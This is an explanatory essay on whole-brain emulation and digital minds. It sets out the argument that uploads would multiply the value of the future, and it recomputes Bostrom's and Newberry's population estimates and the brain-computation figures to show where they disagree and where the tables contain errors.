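# Digital minds and the value of humanity's future: uploads, their moral weight, and existential risk

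## What is the argument that uploads would multiply the value of the future?

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a human mind from a brain into a computer. No one has done it, but it interests philosophers concerned with the long-term future because a given amount of matter and energy might support far more minds on computers than in living bodies. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, a vast grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. His estimate was a little over ten trillion (10¹³) lives if the settlers were biological humans living around its stars. If they were minds running on computers powered by the same stars, it was about 10²⁹, roughly ten thousand trillion times as many.

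If a digital life would be worth about as much as a human one, a future that includes digital lives could hold vastly more value than a purely biological one, and human extinction would destroy vastly more. The argument draws on engineering, philosophy of mind, ethics and decision theory, each with its own vocabulary.

### The terms

Whole-brain emulation is the most discussed route to such minds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to act much like the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind them. For example, a program that runs an old console's games on a laptop emulates the console by reproducing what its processor did with the contents of its memory, though it ignores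 the voltages in the circuits.

An upload is a conscious digital mind that whole-brain emulation of a human would produce. Suppose a laboratory scans a violinist's brain and creates a program that talks about her teachers and complains about her old bow. The program is an upload if it has experiences, and otherwise only a working model of her brain. Some authors call uploads "ems", and others call them "cybernetic lives".

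"Digital mind" is a broader term than "upload" and covers any mind that runs on a computer and has subjective experience, whether copied from a brain or designed from scratch. But usage isn't settled. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) applies the term to AI systems with observable traits, such as agency, personality and intelligence, that make them natural candidates for moral consideration. A system could meet Shiller's criteria without having any experiences, so a count of digital minds in that sense may include systems that aren't conscious.

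A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog itself, but someone who kicks a parked car wrongs at most its owner, because the car has no moral status. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A novelist's misery lowers her welfare even if it improves her books and so benefits her readers.

The total view, a position in population ethics, ranks populations by their total welfare. It puts a planet of two billion people with good lives above a planet of one billion people whose lives are equally good, even though nobody on the larger planet is better off than anybody on the smaller one.

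An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct or permanently and drastically lose its potential. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for dangers that are global in reach and terminal in effect. Examples include an asteroid impact that killed everyone and a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow.

The argument must also account for uncertainty about which future will come about. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a rescue attempt with a 1% chance of saving 500 people and a 99% chance of saving no one has an expected value of five lives saved.

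*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) illustrates how small credences in very large futures can dominate the expected number of future people. Ten billion people per century for a million years would make 10¹⁴ lives. A 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years adds 1% of 10¹⁸, or 10¹⁶, and raises the expected number about a hundredfold. Digital minds are one of the things that could make a future very large.

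### The argument

With these terms in hand, the reasoning has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Humans or their successors can build uploads or other digital minds.
2. Those minds would be conscious.
3. Their lives would count about as much as human lives do.
4. The same resources would support many more of them than of biological humans.
5. Additional good lives make the future better.
6. An existential catastrophe would forfeit those lives.

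Conclusion: reducing existential risk is worth far more than it would be if the future could only be biological.

Premises 1 and 4 are factual claims, which engineers, neuroscientists and physicists may be able to settle. The Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a general reason to accept premise 1. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom points out that the conjecture could fail if some technology is physically possible but too hard to develop however long people try. He adds that having a capability does not imply using it. Even if premise 1 is true, a civilisation that knows how to run trillions of digital minds might choose to run few.

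Premise 4 supplies the multiplication. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, treats digital minds as a constant multiplier that applies to any scenario, whether humanity stays on Earth or fills the galaxy. The method comes down to a short formula. Let N be the number of biological lives a future would hold, f the fraction of its resources that goes to digital minds instead, and r the efficiency ratio, meaning the number of digital lives that the resources of one biological life could support. The future then holds

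N × (1 − f + f × r)

lives in total. If r were a million and f only 1%, the result would be about ten thousand times N. A large efficiency ratio makes even a small digital share outweigh everything else, which is why the argument can tolerate a future in which most resources go elsewhere.

Premise 2 is a claim in the philosophy of mind. Greaves and MacAskill consider it likely enough to matter because leading theories do not hold that consciousness requires biology.

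The third premise is that a digital life would matter morally about as much as a human one. This is an ethical claim, though facts about digital minds bear on it, and it is easy to overlook because it is built into the units usually used to count future lives. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents" and explicitly assumes that the unit will keep its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. Under either convention, a digital life is counted only if it meets this standard. Readers who doubt that digital lives would meet it would need to scale the totals down before drawing conclusions from them.

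Premise 5 is also ethical, and the total view is the simplest theory that implies it, though it has serious rivals. The premise applies only to additional lives that are good. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described a world in which uploads multiply quickly, wages fall, and evolution favours uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise. But if such lives were bad for those who lived them, the total view implies that more of them would make the future worse.

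Premise 6 and the step to the conclusion are about what humanity should do. Bostrom concluded that it should be careful rather than hurry, even though he gave his 2003 figures per second of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few million years loses only a small part of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

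Greaves and MacAskill estimate that if humanity never leaves Earth, the future will contain 10¹⁴ lives without digital minds and 10¹⁸ with them. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The same policy is then worth a million lives in expectation if the future is biological and ten billion if it is digital.

Doubt about the first three premises reduces the expected total only in proportion. If someone gives premise 1 a one-in-ten chance of being true, premise 2 the same chance given premise 1, and premise 3 the same chance given both, then all three together have a one-in-a-thousand chance. A thousandth of 10²⁹ is 10²⁶, still ten trillion times Bostrom's biological figure. Rejecting premise 5 defeats the argument entirely, because extra lives then add no value. The decision rule matters just as much, because someone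 can accept all six premises and still refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes settle what to do. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their assumption about very small probabilities may be essential to their case.

### Why the argument does not depend on personal identity

Much of the philosophical interest in uploading concerns survival. Suppose a scan would destroy Ana's brain, and a program would then wake with her memories and temperament. Before she agrees to the scan, she has good reason to ask whether she would survive in a new form or die and leave behind someone who resembles her.

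The six premises do not depend on whether the upload is the same person as Ana. Either way, a conscious being now exists whose life can go well or badly, and the total view counts that life regardless of whose it is. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for a successful emulation distinguish between a mind emulation and a personal identity emulation. A mind emulation produces the same kind of experiences the original brain would have had. A personal identity emulation also continues the original person, so Ana could rationally care about its future as her own. Premise 2 requires only a mind emulation.

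Newberry cites an estimate that about 100 billion (10¹¹) people have ever lived. Even if all of them had been uploaded and survived the process, they would be a tiny fraction of the 10²⁹ digital lives in Bostrom's estimate for a single second. Almost all the lives in the calculation would belong to minds with no biological past of their own, either new individuals or copies of earlier uploads. Whether several identical copies add as much value as the same number of different people would remain an open question even if philosophers agreed on what survival consists in.

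There could still be many uploads even if most people refused the scan because they thought it would kill them. A few volunteers could provide the originals, since uploads would be easy to copy. The essay *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* makes a similar point about using digital copies in social science, where it is enough that some people would be happy to take part.

Identity matters again for those who reject premise 5 in favour of a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a utilitarian with this view should care a great deal whether people now alive survive long enough to enjoy a settled cosmos. If they were to survive by uploading, she would need to know whether the uploads would be the same people.

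### A short history

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of moving minds out of brains to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined synthetic parts gradually replacing brain cells without a break in consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a central computer stores minds and gives them new bodies. Philosophers used the idea mainly as a thought experiment about mind and identity. Sandberg and Bostrom credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, a 1989 report in which he expected a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections within a few decades. Hans Moravec popularised the idea in *Mind Children*, which describes software replacing a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Hanson's 1994 essay was the first to examine what copyable minds would do to an economy, and it made the large number of uploads a subject in its own right.

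In 2003, Bostrom combined that number with an ethical theory and the risk of extinction. In 2013 he argued that even an extremely small reduction in that risk would have very high expected value. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) extended the estimate from one supercluster to everything humanity might ever reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter for an online reading group, gives the book's total as at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. Newberry reports the corresponding figure for biological lives as 10³⁵. Newberry considers both numbers extremely conservative, because Bostrom allowed each star system only a billion lives per century, fewer than almost every estimate of what the Earth alone could sustain. Newberry also notes that Bostrom was estimating the number of lives that could exist rather than the number to expect.

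Longtermists, who think people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, put these figures to wider use. Greaves and MacAskill adapted Newberry's estimates into a table of futures with and without digital life, in which a civilisation spread across the Milky Way amounts to 10³⁶ lives if biological and 10⁴⁵ if digital. Their argument does not rest entirely on the larger figures. Alongside their main estimate, they work through one of 10¹⁴ future lives, which gives no credence to digital minds or space settlement. *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal*, written for a general audience, refers readers to Bostrom's 2003 numbers for a sense of scale and warns that they are "extremely speculative".

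## How many lives could the same resources support?

Premise 4 holds that the same resources would support many more digital minds than biological humans. Most of the figures philosophers quote for this come from two calculations. Bostrom divided the computing power a star could supply by the computing power a brain needs. Newberry used energy instead, dividing the power of sunlight by the power a brain runs on. The two methods imply nearly the same number of digital minds for a star's full output, but their efficiency ratios differ by a factor of a hundred billion, mostly because Bostrom and Newberry make different assumptions about biological humans.

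### Bostrom's method: counting operations

In 2003 Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster contains 10¹³ stars. He took over an estimate that a civilisation with advanced molecular nanotechnology could get 10⁴² operations per second out of one star by building a planet-sized computer to use its light. He put the human brain's processing power at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and he thought that a convincing virtual environment would not need much more. The number of minds that could run at once is then

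10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

For the biological case, he assumed that about 10¹⁰ humans could live around an average star, so 10¹³ stars could support 10²³ people. The digital population would be 10¹⁵ times as large, or a million billion digital minds for each human.

Bostrom then converted populations into lives per second of delay. If a life lasts a century, a standing population of 10³⁸ means 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second accounts for about 3 × 10²⁸ digital lives or 3 × 10¹³ biological ones. Bostrom rounded the first number up to 10²⁹ and described the second as over 10¹³. Dividing the rounded figures gives a ratio of 10¹⁶, ten times what his inputs imply.

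The speed at which the minds run makes no difference to the total. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain uses a thousand times as many operations per second and lives through a subjective century in about five weeks. A star could therefore power 10²⁵ minds at brain speed or 10²² at a thousand times that speed, and the subjective time would add up to the same amount. (Whether a year of fast experience counts as much as a year of slow experience is an ethical question, which comes later.)

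In 2013 Bostrom kept the figures of 10⁴² operations per star and 10¹⁷ per brain but counted every star that humanity could reach before the expansion of the universe carries it away. He assumed that stars last five billion years on average, so one star yields 10²⁵ minds × 5 × 10⁹ years, or 5 × 10³⁴ years of life. About 2 × 10¹⁹ stars give his total of 10⁵⁴ life-years, which is 10⁵² lives of a century each. For biological humans, he assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years, which gives 10³⁴ life-years. The ratio of digital to biological life-years grew to 10²⁰, mainly because his biological assumptions were more cautious than before.

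In *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom raised the computing power per star as well. He imagined a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, which would capture about 10²⁶ watts. Its computers would work close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that it can cost to erase one bit of information. This gives 10⁴⁷ operations per second, a hundred thousand times the earlier value. The digital total follows in three steps:

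- 10²⁰ stars × 10⁴⁷ operations per second = 10⁶⁷ operations per second
- 10⁶⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds of starlight = 10⁸⁵ operations
- 10⁸⁵ operations ÷ 10²⁷ operations per life = 10⁵⁸ lives

The divisor in the last step comes from multiplying 10¹⁸ operations per second, his figure for running one emulation, by the three billion seconds in a century and rounding down. On the biological side, he assumed that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, with a billion inhabitants for ten million centuries:

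10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives.

Dividing the digital total by the biological one gives 10²³, but Newberry warns that Bostrom did not intend the two figures as a general scaling law. Bostrom thought the biological figure was far too low. He suggested that housing people in large rotating space habitats instead of on planets could raise it to perhaps 10⁴³, which would reduce the digital advantage to a factor of 10¹⁵.

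Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an article on a reference website, uses similar inputs, with about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars and the older figure of 10⁴² operations per second for each. Physics might allow much more computation. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the minimum energy needed for a computation falls with temperature, so a joule supports more computation as the universe cools. They estimate that a civilisation willing to wait could multiply its total computation by as much as 10³⁰. Waiting would help only minds whose energy needs fall with the temperature, not humans, whose bodies need the same warmth and food in any era. Newberry adds that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and that a civilisation might find a way to use some of the rest, perhaps by feeding matter into black holes.

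### Newberry's method: counting watts

Newberry bases his estimate on energy, so he doesn't need to know how many operations a brain performs. The brain uses about 20 watts from food to produce conscious experience, and he assumes that computers could do the same with about 20 watts of solar power. As a further precaution, he assumes that digital minds would get only 1% of the light.

About 10²⁴ watts is available from 1% of the Sun's output. At 20 watts each, that is enough for 5 × 10²² minds, which Newberry rounds to 10²³ for the Solar System. For the Earth, he estimates 140 trillion, or about 10¹⁴. Both figures are lives per century, assuming one life lasts about a century.

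The biological figures start from a United Nations projection of about 11 billion people in 2100. Newberry assumes the population could stay at that level, which he considers cautious because some published estimates of how many people the Earth could support run to hundreds or thousands of billions. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he multiplies by two billion to estimate that the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ people. Most of them would have to live in artificial habitats in space, which Newberry thinks would take less energy to build than settlements on planets, with their gravity and weather.

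He also estimates how long humanity could last in each place. For the Earth, his main value is a million years, based on how long mammal and hominin species tend to last. For the Solar System, he takes the midpoint between a million years and the five billion years the Sun has left. For the galaxy, he sets the upper limit at the end of star formation, about ten trillion years away, and halves the resulting average to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path.

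Newberry's table multiplies capacity by duration for each scenario. "Affectable universe" means the part of the universe that humanity could still influence.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, if humans last as long as *Homo sapiens* data suggest | 10³ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Earth, as long as other hominins | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, as long as other mammals | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
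| Earth, until a mass extinction | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Greaves and MacAskill reuse six of these rows: the mammalian and digital rows for the Earth, both rows for the Solar System, and both for the Milky Way.

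The digital rows show what each region could hold if 1% of its light went to digital minds. In Newberry's formula for mixed futures, digital lives outnumber biological ones roughly when the digital share of resources times the efficiency ratio exceeds one. That takes one part in ten thousand of humanity's resources if the ratio is 10⁴, and one part in a million billion if it is 10¹⁵.

### Errors in the table

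The checks that follow are the present author's own arithmetic on Newberry's printed inputs.

The most important error concerns the Milky Way's biological capacity. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which he puts at 100 to 400 billion. But 10¹⁹ lives multiplied by 10¹¹ stars is 10³⁰, and the table has 10²⁵. The digital row applies the same method correctly (10²³ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁴). The printed figures therefore imply that the galaxy could support a billion times as many digital minds as biological humans, when the method gives a ratio of 10⁴. The error carries over to the affectable universe, where the biological capacity should be about 10⁴⁰ instead of 10³⁵.

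With the correction, the ratio stays at about 10⁴ at every scale, because both capacities grow in proportion to the number of stars. Newberry's model also assumes a constant ratio.

The correction raises the biological totals but does not change the digital ones. At the printed duration, a biological Milky Way would hold 10⁴¹ lives instead of 10³⁶, so digital minds would multiply the number of lives in a galaxy-wide future by ten thousand instead of a billion. Greaves and MacAskill copied the uncorrected row, but their main estimate of the expected number of future lives, 10²⁴, is so far below both figures that the correction does not undermine it.

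Newberry's estimate of 140 trillion minds for the Earth doesn't follow from the numbers in his main text. There he gives the sunlight at the surface as 1,730 terawatts, takes 1% of it and allows 20 watts per mind, which yields fewer than a trillion minds. A footnote has 170,000 terawatts and 12 watts, which do yield 140 trillion. Since 1,730 is very nearly 1% of 170,000, he may have given the usable share as the total in the main text. With the footnote's sunlight and 20 watts per mind, the answer is 85 trillion, which still rounds to 10¹⁴.

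The durations also vary. The text gives the Solar System 25 million centuries, but the table uses 10⁸ centuries in the biological row and 10⁷ in the digital one, so the totals differ by a factor of a thousand even though the capacities differ by a factor of ten thousand. For the affectable universe, the text gives 50 trillion years and the table one trillion. These discrepancies matter little compared with totals that span forty orders of magnitude.

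There is a larger gap in Newberry's example of why even a sceptic should expect a vast future. The example describes "an extremely conservative reader" who gives the Solar System scenario a credence of 10⁻⁴ and rules out anything larger. This reader expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds, with an efficiency ratio of 10⁹. Newberry reports that the model gives 10²⁸ expected lives. But a 10⁻⁴ chance of 10²⁷ lives gives 10²³ expected lives, and digital minds add only a tenth of a percent, because 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ is 10⁻³. The printed answer is a hundred thousand times too high, unless the probability distributions inside the model account for the gap. The Milky Way error cannot explain it, since this reader gives that scenario no credence. Even 10²³ is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, so the lower figure still supports Newberry's point about sceptics.

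### Why the ratio runs from 10⁴ to 10¹⁵

Dividing each estimate into its per-star components shows where the authors part ways.

| Estimate | Digital minds per star | Biological humans per star | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10²⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²¹ |
| Newberry, 2021 | 10²³ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁴ |

(The ratios between Bostrom's totals for 2013 and 2014 are higher than those in the table, mostly because he lets the computers run for longer than the planets stay habitable.)

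Newberry's 10²³ minds use 1% of the Sun's light. With all of it, there would be about 10²⁵, the same as in Bostrom's first two estimates. The figures agree because both rest on almost the same assumption, that a digital mind could run on about as much power as a brain. Newberry reaches it by analogy with the brain, and Bostrom's nanotechnology implies it. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a computer that gets 10⁴² operations per second out of it performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A mind that needs 10¹⁷ operations per second would therefore draw 40 watts.

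Bostrom's and Newberry's ratios differ by a factor of 10¹¹. A factor of a hundred comes from Newberry's precaution of using only 1% of the light. The remaining factor of about a billion comes from how many biological humans each assumes a star can support. Bostrom assumes about as many per star as the Earth might hold, while Newberry lets them spread out until they use the star's entire output.

The efficiency ratio compares how many lives the same resources could support, and Newberry's comparison is much closer to fair for that purpose. Bostrom's 2003 comparison gives the computers a whole star and the humans roughly the light that falls on one planet. But Bostrom wanted a lower bound on the number of lives at stake rather than a measure of efficiency, and he wanted it to hold even for readers who doubt that computers can house minds. His biological figure also suits someone who thinks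 that people would settle planets but never build enough habitats to surround a star.

Newberry's 10⁴ also reflects more than efficiency, because he gives digital minds 1% of the sunlight and biological humans all of it. On his figures, 170,000 terawatts of sunlight support 11 billion people, or about 15 million watts each. A digital mind uses 20 watts, so the same energy would support nearly 10⁶ times as many digital minds as biological humans. The table's 10⁴ is this ratio multiplied by the 1% share. It is the right ratio to put into the formula if the 1% represents energy lost in collection and conversion. But if the 1% is the share of humanity's resources that goes to digital minds, entering both 10⁴ and a 1% share counts that share twice.

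Most of those 15 million watts fall on oceans, deserts and forests and never become food for people. If the Earth could support a trillion people, as some estimates allow, each would account for 170,000 watts and the ratio would drop to about 8,500 to one. In principle it could fall much further. A human body takes in roughly 100 watts as food, about five times what the brain uses. If farming wasted nothing and people needed no energy except food, a digital mind as efficient as the brain would have an advantage of only five to one. The large ratios depend on biological people continuing to need a lot of land and sunlight.

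Bostrom and Newberry disagree mainly about the biological population, so a ratio from one does not fit the other's population. Multiplying Newberry's 2 × 10¹⁹ humans around the Sun by Bostrom's ratio of 10¹⁵ would give 2 × 10³⁴ digital minds in one Solar System, about a billion times more than the Sun could power under either method. For the same reason, someone unsure which ratio is right should not average the two and apply the result to Newberry's biological totals. It is safer to estimate the digital and biological populations separately and compare them only at the end.

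### How much computation a mind needs

Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain in 2003 and 10¹⁸ in 2014. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough later study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

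Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation required to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A crude version on Arbital multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) per neuron and 100 operations per second per synapse, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The article includes the caveat that 100 operations per second may not be enough to simulate a synapse faithfully. Using the mechanistic method, Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. A second method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. He treated the results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

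A third method derives an upper bound on the brain's computation from its energy use. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each useful step of the brain's computation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more steps per second than that. Carlsmith found this reasoning persuasive but not conclusive. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹.

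Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ in the literature. The range remains wide because researchers don't agree on what counts as computation in a brain. Counting only signals that cross synapses gives a low figure. Including the processing inside a neuron's branches, and then the slower chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells, raises it by orders of magnitude. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method assumes that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, as fast as their recovery time after each signal allows. Real neurons are mostly quiet, so these figures look more like an upper limit than a typical load.

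These are all estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities or to represent its activity in some simplified form. An upload may need much more. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to do the tasks a brain does, and a program could do them without copying anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulation ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail is needed.

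The energy bound does not rule out the upper end, because it limits only what the brain itself computes. A digital computer may need a huge number of steps to reproduce chemistry that a cell performs using almost no energy. Newberry's 20 watts is therefore a safer assumption for digital minds designed to be efficient than for faithful copies of brains. Newberry himself suggests that emulations may be far from the most efficient kind of digital person.

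The next table, also the present author's calculation, keeps Bostrom's 10⁴² operations per second per star and varies the computation each mind requires. It gives the ratio of digital minds to biological people, first using Bostrom's 10¹⁰ people per star and then Newberry's 10¹⁹, which assumes that biological people, like digital minds, use all the star's light.

| Operations per second per mind | Minds per star | Ratio to 10¹⁰ people | Ratio to 10¹⁹ people |
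|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 10²¹ | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ | 10² |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹² | 10² | 10⁻⁷ |

Within Carlsmith's plausible range, digital minds would be at least a million times as efficient as biological humans. But if faithful emulation required more than about 5 × 10²² operations per second, biological humans who used the star's entire energy output would outnumber uploads. At 10³⁰ operations per second, they would outnumber uploads by ten million to one. Premise 4 could therefore be false for uploads but true for other digital minds.

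Better hardware would raise the figure in every row, but Bostrom's 10⁴⁷ operations per second would not necessarily add five zeros. The Sun's output is just enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits per second at room temperature, so his figure allows one erased bit per operation. As Carlsmith notes, a floating-point operation consists of many simpler logical steps, so a star could perform far fewer than 10⁴⁷ floating-point operations per second unless the hardware avoids erasing bits along the way.

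Counting operations also leaves out memory and communication, and Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough of both. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a simplified network with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain has, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Signals between neurons travel in messages too small to use the computer's network well, and the synapses take up so much memory that the program recalculates connections when it needs them instead of storing them. The run simulated a generic brain rather than emulating a particular one, and its speed in FLOP/s doesn't measure what a mind requires. But the result suggests that a computer with a high enough peak speed may still be much too small.

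### What could exist and what to expect

Capacity figures describe what a region could hold if a civilisation used it fully. An estimate of expected lives must also account for futures in which humanity dies out early, stays on Earth or never builds digital minds. Newberry's model includes such futures and gives an overall estimate of about 10³⁰ expected lives, compared with 10⁵⁴ in his largest scenario.

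Even 10³⁰ is low compared with the figures in Newberry's own table. A 1% credence in a biological Milky Way would by itself add 10³⁴ lives to the expected number, and Newberry argues that nobody should consider that scenario negligible. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario given any credence tends to determine the expected number.

They respond by choosing figures well below what the table would support. A credence of 10⁻²¹ in a digital Milky Way would be enough on its own to give their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected lives. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in a biological Solar System, with no credence in digital minds. A reader can accept either number without taking a view on the efficiency ratio.

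The number of digital minds over the next few decades may depend little on capacity. Shiller made two projections, one from the likely demand for AI systems with mind-like traits and one from the growth of computing power. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He thinks computing power is unlikely to be the limit, and that what people want from these systems and how comfortable they are with person-like ones will matter more. A few billion would be less than a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ that Newberry thinks the Earth's sunlight could support.

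## Can uploads be built, and would there be so many?

The totals in the last section are the numbers of digital minds that a planet or a star could power. That many will exist only if someone learns to build them and people then keep making them until energy runs short. Both steps are uncertain. By 2025, neuroscientists had complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains but no validated emulation of any animal. Human birth rates have fallen for decades, even though the Earth could feed more people than it does.

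### How emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom divide uploading into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. Technicians would first preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice finely enough to show individual synapses. Software would then correct distortions in the images, follow each neuron from slice to slice, locate the synapses and estimate the type and properties of each cell. The output would be a database of the brain's parts. A computer would then run a mathematical model of all these parts, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Slicing destroys the brain, so the person would already be dead or would die in the process.

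In principle, the method requires only a full description of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, not an understanding of how the brain produces thought. Suppose rhythmic firing across the brain binds colours and shapes into a single perception. A correct model of the neurons will produce that rhythm even if its builders don't know what it does. In practice, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the builders to need some theory to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the model works.

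The hardest question is how much detail a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has what they call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on every detail of what happens at some smaller scale. Computers have this property, which is why a console emulator can ignore voltages, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep changing large ones. If the brain's separation is at the synapse, a model could replace the chemistry inside each synapse with a simple rule for how it passes on signals.

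Small events in a brain can have large effects. In one experiment, stimulating individual neurons influenced decisions based on the senses. But an emulation doesn't have to match what the original would do at every moment. Brains are noisy, and a model whose errors are smaller than that noise would behave in a way the original might have behaved.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank models of the brain by detail on eleven levels, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. A level 4 model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. Level 5 adds the ion channels and electric currents in each cell's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to their roadmap, participants roughly agreed that emulation would require a model at levels 4 to 6. Two participants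 thought that simpler models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which represent the states and positions of protein complexes.

These were informed guesses by a small group, and the question remains open. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) among the things an emulation might need. They think only a cycle of modelling and experiment can settle the question.

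### Maps, simulations and emulations

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. A working model of those neurons is only a simulation, not an emulation, unless it also reproduces the causal processes inside the brain. To validate an emulation, researchers must check its predictions against the living animal in situations they did not use to build it.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

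The next table combines their findings with figures from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the short summary published alongside the report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, from about ten worms | About half the neurons | A few behaviours, with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Eye movements and swimming responses |
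| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, tested on a few circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About a million neurons in the cortex | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Tiny samples from patients | Simplified networks of similar size |

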